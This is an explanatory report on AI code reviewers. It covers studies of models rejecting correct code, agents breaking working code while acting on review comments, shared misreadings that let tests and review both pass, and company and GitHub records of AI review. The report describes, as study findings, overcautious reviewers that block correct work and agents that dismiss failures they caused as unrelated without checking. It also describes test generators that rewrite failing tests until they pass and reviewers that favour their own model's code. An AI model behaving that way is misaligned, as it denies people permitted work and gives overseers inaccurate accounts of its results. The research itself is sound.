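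Some of the dismissals look sound. In one, a reviewer had called a component unused, and the second agent found two places outside the diff that used it. Another is less convincing. The reviewer objected that part of a page had a fixed height and wouldn't resize with the window, and the second agent replied that an existing page did the same, but that page might have the same defect.

Filters that sort the output of static analysers face the same problem. When most warnings are false, a filter can judge nearly all of them correctly and still discard many real bugs. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested several filters on warnings from a company's code. The best one judged 93% to 94% of the warnings correctly, but its recall was below the 90% that companies expect, so some manual review remained necessary.

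### Correct code judged to be wrong

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) measured how often models reject correct code, an error the paper calls overcorrection. They took more than 700 short Python tasks from three benchmarks and paired each task's description with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models judged whether each program met its description, without running it. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the most detailed asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a corrected program.

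The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected on MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

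On all three benchmarks, every model rejected more correct programs with the most detailed prompt than when asked only for a verdict. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects. The detailed prompt usually reduced false passes. GPT-4o's false passes on MBPP fell from 19 to almost none, but its false blocks rose from 184 to 451.

All three prompts ask for the verdict first, so the explanation comes too late to inform it. These results therefore don't mean that models should give a verdict without thinking. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of models reviewing code that describes computer hardware, also found that they routinely rejected correct code, and that asking for the reasoning before the verdict brought the largest improvement. A team that wants an explanation should probably ask for it first.

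Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given for 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the reason was a supposed logic error, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. Another 14% cited a requirement that the description didn't contain. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore style would prevent few of these rejections. BMad Method's *Adversarial Review*, a guide for developers who use coding agents, warns that an AI told to find problems will report some that don't exist.

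The rates in the table are probably too high for a current agent that can run code. Most of the models were old or small, and the tasks were short functions, not pull requests. Some task descriptions are also ambiguous, so rejecting the benchmark's official solution may be defensible. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, rejected more than half of the correct programs on MBPP, and Qiu and Gill built their reviewer and critic on the same model.

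### Testing an objection by running the code

Jin and Chen propose a filter that uses a model's proposed fix to check whether the model was right to reject a program. The filter runs the original program and the fixed one on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o.

| Original program | Model's fix | What the filter does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Overturns the rejection |
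| Passes | Fails | Overturns the rejection |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests and lets the model judge again, up to twice |

Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced the share of correct programs that were blocked from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, another benchmark. False passes rose by at most 2.5 percentage points.

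A team would probably gain less, because few projects have tests as thorough for their size as the benchmarks do. CI has normally run a project's existing tests by the time the reviewer sees a change, so the filter would depend mainly on the extra tests. At the shop, the faulty loyalty code and a correct fix both pass the tests for €24, €26 and €35. Unless an extra test covers a case such as €25, the filter would find no difference and overturn a correct objection. It could also overturn one if the reviewer had found a real bug but written a bad fix.

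### When an agent acts on the objections

An agent told to fix everything in a review may change working code in response to a mistaken objection that a person might ignore. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports a small experiment on this. Imbue took 15 Python tasks on which an agent's code already passed all the tests, had a reviewing agent called Vet examine the code, and gave the findings to other agents to fix.

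Vet raised issues in 8 of the 15 working changes. Six were requests for more tests, and two were possible logic errors or crashes. After the fixes, one task failed tests that it had passed before, because the fixing agent had changed more than the review asked for. The rest mostly stayed the same. With only 15 tasks, the true share that would get worse could be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. Not all the objections were mistaken, since working code may still need more tests. But a check that blocked on any finding would have stopped more than half of these changes.

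Imbue describes another case in which the reviewer asked only for tests. Claude Opus had correctly fixed how a web browser reads colours. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added the tests but also rewrote the rounding. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

Longer reviews led to larger edits. Sonnet changed an average of 46 lines when it received the full review and 19 when it received a summary. Opus changed 11 lines with the full review and 9 with the summary. On one task, the full review led Sonnet to edit eight files, and the number of tests passed fell from 16 to 8 out of 17, whereas it stayed at 16 with the summary. Telling the agent to make a fix only when it was confident eliminated the worst failures. Across Imbue's wider experiment, review and fixing together produced no statistically significant change in the average test score.

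### More false blocks than correct ones

Even a reviewer that rejects far fewer correct changes than Jin and Chen's models can block more correct changes than defective ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, the check blocked 70 defective changes and 90 correct ones (10% of the correct changes). It approved 30 defective changes and 810 correct ones. The check is useful because it lowers the share of defective changes from 10% of those submitted to 3.6% of those approved. But an engineer who overrode every block without reading it would be right in 90 cases out of 160. Engineers will be strongly tempted to skip reading the objections, since reading them takes time and is unnecessary more often than not.

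The next table shows what happens if people override some blocks at random. It also includes a hypothetical critic that removes two thirds of the false blocks and a tenth of the correct ones.

| Setup | Correct blocks that hold | False blocks that hold | Defects merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer alone, no overrides | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Reviewer alone, half of blocks overridden | 35 | 45 | 65 |
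| Reviewer and critic, no overrides | 63 | 30 | 37 |
| Reviewer and critic, a fifth of blocks overridden | 50 | 24 | 50 |

If nobody overrides blocks, adding the critic lets more defects through. But if fewer false blocks lead people to override a fifth of the blocks instead of half, the critic reduces the number of defects merged from 65 to 50. These override rates are invented, and the benefit depends on how people react to fewer false blocks.

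Trębacz and colleagues accepted somewhat lower recall in OpenAI's reviewer for a similar reason. They argue that people bypass a system that is slow or noisy, and they want each finding to be worth more than it costs:

```text
P(correct) × cost saved  >  cost of checking + P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose each block takes half an hour to check, and a false block adds another hour of delay and argument. If 70 of 160 blocks are correct, blocking saves time overall when each defect caught saves more than about 2.4 hours of work on average. If only 20 of the 1,000 changes are defective, there are 14 correct blocks and 98 false ones, and each defect caught would have to save more than 11 hours on average.

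### Evidence that people stop listening

Several teams report that false alarms make people ignore correct warnings, but they provide little data. *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* describes developers who received more than 40 findings on a pull request, discovered after an hour that a third were wrong, and began to ignore the tool. Cloudflare says developers quickly learn to ignore speculative warnings. Both accounts come from people who had built a system to solve this problem.

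Public programmes that pay for reports of security flaws give firmer evidence of what happens when most reports are false. According to *Refute-or-Promote*, the software project curl permanently closed its programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The closure also removed the reward for the few people who had found real flaws. But these reports came from outsiders, maintainers had to investigate each one, and the confirmed share was far lower than the 44% in the example.

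Cloudflare tries to limit false blocks by restricting which breaches can cause them. In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann explains that the reviewer can comment on any approved engineering standard, but a breach can count against approval only if the standard says "MUST" and the company has separately decided to enforce it. The reviewer had flagged close to 230,000 breaches and withheld approval over almost 16,000, or about 7%. Requiring a written rule should prevent blocks based on invented requirements, though an agent can still misread a rule. Reimann doesn't report how many of the 16,000 were mistaken.

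None of these accounts measures whether people override more correct blocks when false blocks become common. Counting overrides wouldn't show this, because overriding a false block is the right decision. To measure it, a team would need someone other than the change's author to judge a sample of overridden blocks, and would need to compare the share of correct blocks that people override in periods with many false blocks and periods with few.

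## How the same error can pass the tests as well as the review

The implementer often writes the tests along with the code, so the same misunderstanding can end up in both. Tests can therefore miss a defect that the reviewer also misses, even though their results don't depend on how confidently an agent argues.

### One misreading, from request to merge

Suppose the online shop starts accepting gift vouchers. The owner asks the implementer to add them to the checkout and says that customers should still earn one point for every ten euros they spend. The owner means the money a customer pays after using a voucher, but the implementer thinks "spend" refers to the full price of the order.

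The implementer writes code that calculates the points before subtracting the voucher. It adds a test in which a customer buys €40 of goods with a €10 voucher and earns 4 points, although the owner would have said 3. The test passes, and the implementer writes in the description that points work with vouchers and all tests pass. The reviewing agent looks for evidence of what the code should do, finds the test, sees that the code gives the same answer and approves. The passing tests and the approval both depend on the implementer's reading of one sentence.

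The tests for the rounding change, by contrast, checked for the right answers, but none of them used €25. A reviewer can notice a missing case and ask for a test. It is harder to object to the voucher code, because a passing test seems to prove the objection wrong.

### Tests written after faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often a model's tests catch faults in its own code. They had five models write ten solutions to each task in three sets of Python problems. They kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers, dropped those with obvious faults, and chose the hardest remaining one for each task. Each model then wrote tests for its faulty solution. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

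Tests detected about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in the conversation that contained its code, and about 25% when it wrote them in a fresh session from the task description alone. All five models did better without the code. A fresh session didn't help if it included the code, and adding the task description to the code raised detection by only about two percentage points. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't solve the problem either.

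The tests covered similar shares of the program's lines whether or not the model had seen the code when writing them. Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, even though they often triggered faulty behavior less than the others did. This suggests that a model that has seen the code often tests the faulty case but records the wrong answer as the expected one. Konstantinou and colleagues didn't directly measure whether the expected answers were correct.

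Writing tests first is therefore an easy but limited improvement. Tests written without access to the code still missed three quarters of the faults. Some of those misses may come from the same misunderstanding that produced the code, and others may have occurred because the faults were deliberately chosen to be hard. The models were also mostly small, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

An agent can also discard the evidence when a test fails. Many test generators treat a failing test as wrong and rewrite it until it passes. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) describes a system that keeps failing tests that seem to reveal a fault. Two of the paper's authors examined 167 of these tests and confirmed that 154 revealed real bugs. Model-written tests can therefore find faults, as long as they are not rewritten to match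 the code.

### What a passing test suite shows

In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had models write 50 tests for each of many programming-contest problems. The test suites often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions. Where official tests were available, the models' solutions passed the models' own tests much more easily than the official ones. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign of blind spots, though it would also happen if the models' tests were easy.

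They also found that models' errors cluster together, while people's are more varied. Test suites built mainly from model-generated data missed many human-written bugs but far fewer model-written ones. This supports the idea that such tests reflect the errors models tend to make. But it doesn't show that a model's tests miss its own errors, because the weakness was against human mistakes.

Adding more tests of the same kind brings diminishing returns. If each test has a chance p of exposing a fault, and the tests' successes have an average correlation ρ, Ma and colleagues estimate that the detection rate can't rise above

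```text
1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)
```

If each test has a 20% chance of exposing the fault, fifty independent tests would almost certainly expose it. If the tests have a correlation of 0.1, fifty of them are equivalent to about eight independent ones and expose the fault about 85% of the time. An unlimited number of tests with that correlation would expose it only 89% of the time.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on building 73 software features in several stages. Each stage had hidden tests based on the original developers' tests. When an agent's own last test run passed, its code passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. When that run failed, the code still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failure, the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its work or already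 present before it started, but it had checked this on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages.

In 239 stages with no earlier failures, an agent's checks covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Just over half of these failures came from faulty logic or a misread specification. One of the researchers examined 60 such stages by hand. In 46, the specifications stated or implied the behavior that the agent got wrong, and in the other 14 it followed from the existing code. The information needed to write a correct test was therefore available.

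*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) reports a similar weakness in checks that agents build into their programs. These checks missed at least half of the failures in four of the five areas studied, even though the failures were detectable.

### When the reviewer writes its own tests

A reviewer doesn't have to rely on the implementer's tests. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, let ten models write and run tests while reviewing finished work. Each model judged 1,090 wrong implementations. For each one, it also separately judged a correct implementation of the same request by the same author. The table shows four of the ten models.

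| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Pairs that the reviewer's tests told apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 3.3% |

As blocking checks, the Claude models would let most of these defects through, while GPT-6 Astra would block more correct changes than it approved. These results are much worse than on CRBugBench, where Opus 5 found most of the known bugs, probably partly because the implementers normally submitted this code after their own tests passed, so the easy errors were already gone. Models also wrote the specifications, and some errors may depend on details that a reviewer could reasonably interpret differently.

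The reviewers didn't know who had written the code, but the three GPT models among them were more lenient with code from their own model, whether or not it worked. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own model's wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They rejected 14% to 34% of their own model's correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. The reviews took place in fresh sessions, where Khullar and colleagues had found little sign of such leniency. Perhaps these reviewers compare code with what they would have written and reject it when it differs.

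*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports better results from tests written in a separate session. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from detailed specifications and wrote tests for them. A second session of the same model wrote tests from the specification alone, then added more after reading the code. The researchers planted 46 faults and ran each set of tests on them. The implementer's tests caught 85.1% of the faults, and the second session's caught 95.4%.

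Several of the extra faults involved interactions that the implementer had programmed correctly but never tested. In one service, a key attached to each payment prevents a retry from charging the customer twice. The key must be tied to the user so that it still works after they log in again. The implementer got this right in every run, but its tests would still have passed if somebody had later tied the key to the login session.

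Sion and April found no case in which code and tests shared a misreading, because all 15 programs the implementer wrote were correct. That is evidence against assuming a capable model will often misread a precise specification. It also means the study couldn't test whether a fresh session catches a mistake that comes from the implementer's own misreading. When GPT-5.5, a model from another company, did the second session's job, it caught only 85.1% of the faults, though it may just be a weaker tester.

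Tests written from a specification can also block correct programs. In Sion and April's study, no more than 2.3% of the tests were wrong, but one failing test was enough to block a release. After the researchers corrected a fault in the software that ran the tests, the second session's tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. If each test in a suite of 60 has a 1% chance of being wrong, the suite has about a 45% chance of containing at least one wrong test. Cuadron and Gupta report that suites written from the specification by four models passed the correct human-written program only 30% to 56% of the time.

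### Zietsman's argument

Zietsman (2026) argues that AI review is circular when the reviewer has no outside statement of what the code should do, because it then checks the code against itself. If the writer and reviewer are also from the same model family, they tend to share blind spots. A model from another company may not share them, but it still lacks a statement of what the owner wanted. Zietsman therefore wants both varied models and a separate specification.

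The specification should be executable, meaning that a computer can run it as a test. His examples use behavior-driven development, in which people describe the expected behavior in structured sentences and a tool links each sentence to code. For the voucher change, the owner could write:

```gherkin
Scenario: Points on an order with a voucher
  Given an order of €40
  And a voucher worth €10
  When the customer pays
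  Then the customer earns 3 points
```

This scenario would fail on the implementer's code, whatever the implementer and reviewer believed about points.

Zietsman ran three small experiments, each with five Python functions. Every function had one planted bug and a scenario written to catch it. The AI reviewers saw the code without the scenarios and reviewed every function five times.

The first experiment went against Zietsman's hypothesis. It used five textbook bugs, such as an error in the leap-year rule and a search loop that stops at the wrong point, and Claude found all of them in every run. Zietsman then narrowed the claim to rules that a reader can't infer from the code.

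The second experiment used conventions from particular fields. Claude always caught an insurance calculation that assumed a 365-day year, a tax calculation that ignored the brackets, and an aircraft maintenance rule that required two limits to be reached when either should have been enough. It caught an error in the size of a share-option pool in four runs out of five. It never caught the error in a function that estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between two known values, where bond traders use a logarithmic method. In all five runs it raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

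In the third experiment, four reviewers looked for five more errors of this kind. The table shows how many of the five runs caught each one.

| Planted error | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fuel reserves swapped between jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the "gas day" used in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
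| Medical code for the cause of an injury allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong order of weights in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Error in an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel error gave jets a reserve of 45 minutes instead of 30, and piston aircraft 30 instead of 45. In every run, Claude's output gave the swapped figures as the correct rule. If Claude had written the function and its tests, it might well have put the same mistake in both. Gemini had the rule right, so using a different model was enough to catch this error. Changing models did not help with the medical rule, which all four missed.

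### How well the argument holds

The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments because Zietsman had written them to do so. In ordinary work, nobody knows in advance which case will go wrong, and the shop's owner might never have thought to write a scenario for €25. Zietsman acknowledges this and describes the results as directional. Fifteen functions are too few to estimate how often such errors occur, and reviewing one function twenty times reveals little about other functions. Because the bugs were planted, the experiments also don't show that a model would make the mistakes it failed to notice.

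A reviewer can check code against more than the code itself. In the first experiment, Claude had no specification, but its training had covered the leap-year rule. A model's general knowledge is an outside reference, though an unreliable one. Most reviewing agents also receive a description of the change, and some can read the original request. A rule found only in a company's internal documents would still be hard for them to check.

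An accident in the second experiment suggests that a specification can help even if it isn't executable. In the experiment's first version, short descriptions inside the functions stated the correct conventions, and Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman rewrote the descriptions because they were acting as specifications. A plain sentence from someone who knows the rule may therefore give a reviewer much of what it needs, although a scenario also runs every time the code changes.

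A specification can be wrong or incomplete. If the owner writes 4 points by mistake, the scenario will enforce the mistake and block correct code. Even the specification in the repeated Knight-Leveson experiment had ambiguities that led several agents to the same wrong answer. Sion and April deliberately left some questions open, such as how one service should treat an empty payment key. The second session often raised this question before it had seen any code, but the implementer never raised it. A team can find ambiguities by having a second session read the specification before it sees any code, provided that a person who knows the answer settles them.

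Zietsman would check behavior with specifications and tests and have AI reviewers look mainly at structure, such as a half-finished move to a new design. That would lose a benefit of AI review, since Opus 5 found most of the CRBugBench bugs that the projects' own tests had missed.

### What five other checks can expose

The most useful second check depends on the error that the implementer and reviewer share.

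| Check | Shared error it can expose | Shared error it can leave hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceptance tests written by a person | Both agents misread the request | The person makes the same mistake or overlooks the case |
| Executable specification | Both agents depart from behavior that somebody wrote down | The scenario is missing or wrong |
| Property-based tests | Both agents overlook an unusual input | The property contains the misreading |
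| Mutation testing | Both agents trust tests that would miss a fault | The tests expect the wrong answer |
| Running the code | Both agents are wrong about what the code does | Both agents are wrong about what it should do |

An acceptance test checks whether a change does what its owner asked for. The shop's owner can supply the 3 in the voucher example without reading any code. Such tests are safer when hidden from the implementer, because an agent that sees them may write code that passes without meeting the request. Telling the agent only that its work failed can still help. Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests and checked the work with hidden tests. When they told an agent only that verification had failed and let it try once more, the average share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%.

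An executable specification offers the same protection if its content comes from someone who knows what the change is for. Agents can now draft scenarios in minutes, but if the implementer drafts the voucher scenario and the owner approves it without noticing the 4, the specification will contain the same misreading.

In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool tries many inputs. For the loyalty code, one such rule is that spending €10 more always earns exactly one more point. The faulty code breaks this rule, because €25 earns two points and €35 earns four. Nobody has to know how `round` works or think of €25, but the tool does have to try an amount halfway between two multiples of ten. With 100 random amounts in whole euros, it almost certainly will. With amounts in euros and cents, only one in 1,000 is exactly halfway, so 100 random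 tries have a less than 10% chance of including one. The test would miss the voucher error, because the rule also holds when points are based on the full price.

Mutation testing checks the tests. A tool makes small changes to the program, producing versions called mutants, and runs the tests on each. If the tests still pass, they don't detect the change. Suppose one mutant of the loyalty code rounds halves up. The tests for €24, €26 and €35 pass on both versions, so they don't establish what should happen at €25. Somebody still has to decide which version is right, and an agent that trusts the original code would add a test expecting two points. Mutation testing also wouldn't expose the voucher error, because a test that expects 4 points can still catch plenty of mutants. Tests that catch most mutants can also miss subtler faults. In Sion and April's study, the implementer's tests caught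 a median of 95.2% of mutants across the three services, but missed about 15% of the planted faults.

Running code corrects an agent's false beliefs about what the code does, though reviewing agents seldom run it. An agent that runs `round(2.5)` sees that the result is 2, even if it believed that halves always round up. But an agent that runs the voucher code and gets 4 points won't notice the error unless it knows that the owner wanted 3.

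Using a program for real work can reveal errors that its tests miss. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes agents that wrote their own version of `make`, a tool that builds software from source code. The program passed all the agents' tests, but at first it could build little more than a simple C program. Attempts to build real software exposed missing features that the tests had not covered, and adding them took about another week.

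## What records from repositories and companies show

Experiments test reviewing agents on bugs that researchers have planted or collected. Records from real projects show how teams use these agents, including how often one AI product reviews another's code and what developers do with the comments. The records show much less about how many defects get through, because most count comments, approvals and hours instead of bugs.

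### How much AI-written code gets an AI review

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests in public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. AI products reviewed 248,641 of them at least once. The product that wrote the change also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, including 4,773 changes that had both kinds of review. They found only 40 same-product and 57 cross-product cases in the first quarter of 2025, but by the third quarter there were 57,080 and 25,492, respectively.

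Selvanayagam and Ghaleb identified authors and reviewers by two kinds of signature. Some agents add a fixed piece of text to their work, as Claude Code does when it lists Claude as a co-author. Others post from an account that only the vendor controls. A branch name beginning with `codex/` was not enough, because anyone can choose such a name. They discarded 1.7 million of their 4.6 million candidates, nearly all because a branch name was the only evidence.

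The counts are lower bounds because some agents leave no signature, vendors can remove theirs, and some ways of merging a change may strip it out. The search also excluded private repositories, where companies do much of their work. But the true share of agent-written changes with an AI review could be lower than the reported 8.8%. It would be 6.5% if a million of the discarded candidates were agent-written and none had an AI review.

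Most of the same-product reviews, about 80%, were by Copilot on Copilot's own changes. Other products had very different patterns.

| Product that wrote the change | Changes with an AI review | Share reviewed by the same product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 173,957 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 68,848 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 4,982 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 2,309 | 0% |
| Claude Code | 2,052 | 0.5% |

These figures can't be used to count same-model reviews, because a product may run several models and different products may run the same model. Copilot may write a change with one model and review it with another, and it may review a Cursor change with the same model Cursor used to write it. Public records rarely include the name of the model used. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also didn't look at human reviews, so a person may have read many of these changes too.

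### Whether developers act on the comments

The software company Atlassian built an AI code reviewer, RovoDev, for its own engineers. It only comments, and people decide what to merge. In *RovoDev Code Reviewer*, Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues (2026) followed it for a year in more than 1,900 repositories, where it wrote over 54,000 comments. They counted a comment as resolved if the next commit changed the lines in question and fixed the issue. In mid-July 2025, developers resolved 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human comments.

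*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), an older study, found a much higher rate. It examined 4,335 pull requests at Beko, a maker of home appliances. A reviewer based on GPT-4 commented on the most recent 1,568. Pull request authors marked 73.8% of a sample of 1,408 comments as "resolved", though the share ranged from 55% in one project to 90% in another.

The Beko figure measures what authors reported, which may differ from what they changed. Under a policy introduced partway through the study, authors had to label every comment before they could close a pull request. Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some may have chosen "resolved" for suggestions they hadn't implemented. The commits give some sign of this. Authors marked about 1,040 comments as resolved, but Cihan and colleagues counted only 157 commits after review comments, 88 of them before any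 person had commented. Even if all 157 commits responded to the AI reviewer, each would have had to address more than six comments on average, and the reviewer left fewer than four on an average pull request.

### Why an adopted comment may not have prevented a defect

An implementer can adopt every review comment and still leave a defect in the code. Suppose a reviewer of the shop's loyalty change asks only for a clearer variable name and a longer function description. The implementer makes both edits, but customers who spend €25 still lose a point. At Atlassian, comments about readability, maintainability and bugs were among the types most often resolved.

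Even a comment about a real bug may have made no difference to users, because a test or a human reviewer might have caught the bug anyway. Developers also sometimes accept bad advice. In Imbue's experiment, an agent that acted on review comments broke working code.

Another reason for caution is that a small model filters RovoDev's comments before developers see them. Atlassian says in a post about the filter that it trained the model on more than 53,000 earlier comments, counting a comment as good if a code change followed. The filter therefore selects for comments that developers will act on. That should raise the resolution rate, but the extra resolved comments need not be about bugs. Developers can easily accept a request to rename a variable, but they may dismiss a correct warning about a rare case as a distraction, and the filter could learn to remove such warnings.

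An AI reviewer can also have a high adoption rate and still raise few of the issues that people notice. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues ran RovoDev on 1,468 older pull requests, only 7% got a comment that closely matched one from a human reviewer. Some of RovoDev's other comments were probably useful, and nobody checked how many of the human reviewers' concerns were serious bugs.

### Time to merge, and what developers complain about

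Pull requests with RovoDev comments took a median of 14.35 hours to merge, 31% less than the 20.73 hours for those without. Nobody assigned the comments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the size of the change. In a second analysis, which covered 77 weeks, merging became faster after Atlassian released the tool widely. This analysis had no comparison group, so another change at the company around the same time could explain the improvement.

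At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose instead, but not in every project.

| | Before the AI reviewer | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min |

Cihan and colleagues suggest that developers spent the extra time dealing with comments. Much of the data also comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday.

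An AI reviewer can also give maintainers more to review. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, used the release of Copilot's reviewer in February 2025 as a natural experiment. The number of pull requests rose sharply after open-source projects adopted it. People later submitted fewer, but automated accounts kept submitting more. Changes by people were merged faster than before, while changes by automated accounts took longer. These accounts mostly ran older, rule-based programs for routine updates. Agents wrote only 1.7% of the pull requests, so the slowdown may not apply to changes by agents.

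Developers complained mainly about irrelevant or incorrect comments. One at Atlassian reported that RovoDev had mistaken JavaScript for PHP. At Beko, some disliked suggestions outside the scope of the task, and one said that every fix triggered another review with increasingly useless comments. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) reports that experts found reviews that were too long, irrelevant or wrong. All three companies used models that are now old.

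These complaints provide little evidence about missed defects, though one person at Beko warned that reviewers might assume the bot would have reported any other issue. At Atlassian, people left fewer comments on changes that had RovoDev comments, an average of 2.87 compared with 4.45 on changes without them. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret this as a lighter workload, but people may also have been reading less carefully. At Beko, the number of human comments did not change significantly.

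### How people respond to agent-written changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and output had nearly doubled.

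The number of pull requests per reviewer had done the same. Within months of the order, automated reviews covered more changes than human reviews did, and people increasingly approved changes without commenting. He and colleagues could see this because they counted people and bots separately. Bots produced about 38% of the review records and half of the comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that, without this separation, machine comments can make it look as though people are putting more effort into review than they are.

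Despite the thinner human review, the share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat, as did fixes after merging. This is the most reassuring result in these records, though reverts and fixes only reflect problems that somebody noticed. At a flat rate, the number of reverted changes also grows with output, so an engineer who merges twice as many changes will have twice as many reverted.

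An approval without comments may mean that the change was good. *Pomona* (2026) describes an agent at Bloomberg that makes small improvements to code quality. It opened 39 pull requests in 55 working days, and the team accepted 32. Of those, 28 needed no further commits, and 25 drew no comments beyond the mandatory review. Small changes like these are easy to check, so the lack of comments doesn't show whether the review was careful or careless.

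Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, looked for a problem that reviewers might overlook, in which an agent writes a new function when the project already has one that does the same job. If a project had two rounding functions, for example, a developer could later correct one and forget the other. For each pull request, they took the new function that most resembled existing code and scored the resemblance. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, but these scores cover only one project, crewAI.

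Huang and colleagues also used a language model to classify the emotions in human review comments across a larger set of Python projects. Comments on agents' changes were more often neutral or joyful, and less often angry or disgusted, than comments on people's changes. They suspect that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. But people may see no point in being angry with a machine, and the researchers didn't check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicated code. The classifier was trained on ordinary English, so it may misclassify technical discussion.

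A merge is weak evidence of quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a static analyser on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by AI agents. Most of the new problems it flagged concerned maintainability. Bugs were rarer but often severe. The five agents had similar rates of new problems once the size of the changes was taken into account. The study did not confirm that the flagged problems caused failures, or compare the fixes with ones written by people.

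### When implementer and reviewer read the same wrong instruction

Suppose the shop's `AGENTS.md`, its file of instructions for coding agents, contains the line "Round points with Python's `round`, which rounds halves up." An implementer that follows this line writes the faulty loyalty code, and a reviewing agent that reads the same file approves the code because it follows the project's rule. A wrong instruction can mislead another vendor's model just as a wrong description can, and it can affect more code because agents reread the file for every later change.

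Few people check instruction files closely. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* examined 2,870 pull requests that changed instruction files in 2,246 GitHub repositories. In only 27.6% did any reviewer, human or AI, raise a real concern about the instructions. In another third, reviewers commented on the pull request but not on the instructions, which often came with a larger code change. The share without proper review is probably higher across all pull requests, because the study included only those with at least one comment from someone other than the author.

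About a third of the changes were disclosed as written by AI or with its help. Both author and reviewer were known for 2,675 pull requests. In 148 of these, AI wrote or helped write the change and the only reviewer was also an AI. Many review comments contained no judgement of the code. About 40% of AI reviewers' comments only summarised the change, and 19% of human reviewers' comments were bare approvals.

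The researchers then collected 1,912 manually confirmed concerns that people had raised, and ran three reviewing agents on the same changes. OpenCode, using DeepSeek-v4-pro, found 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 found 3.2%, and Codex with GPT-5.5 found 1.3%. Together the three agents found 6.9%.

These figures are very low, partly because of the test. An agent got credit only if the judges could quote a passage that raised the same concern as the person. A third of the concerns were about something missing from the file, and there may be many reasonable things to add. Others were about whether a rule should exist at all, which depends on what the project's maintainers want. The agents also used their ordinary code-review commands, without special guidance on instruction files, and nearly a third of Codex's reviews were very short.

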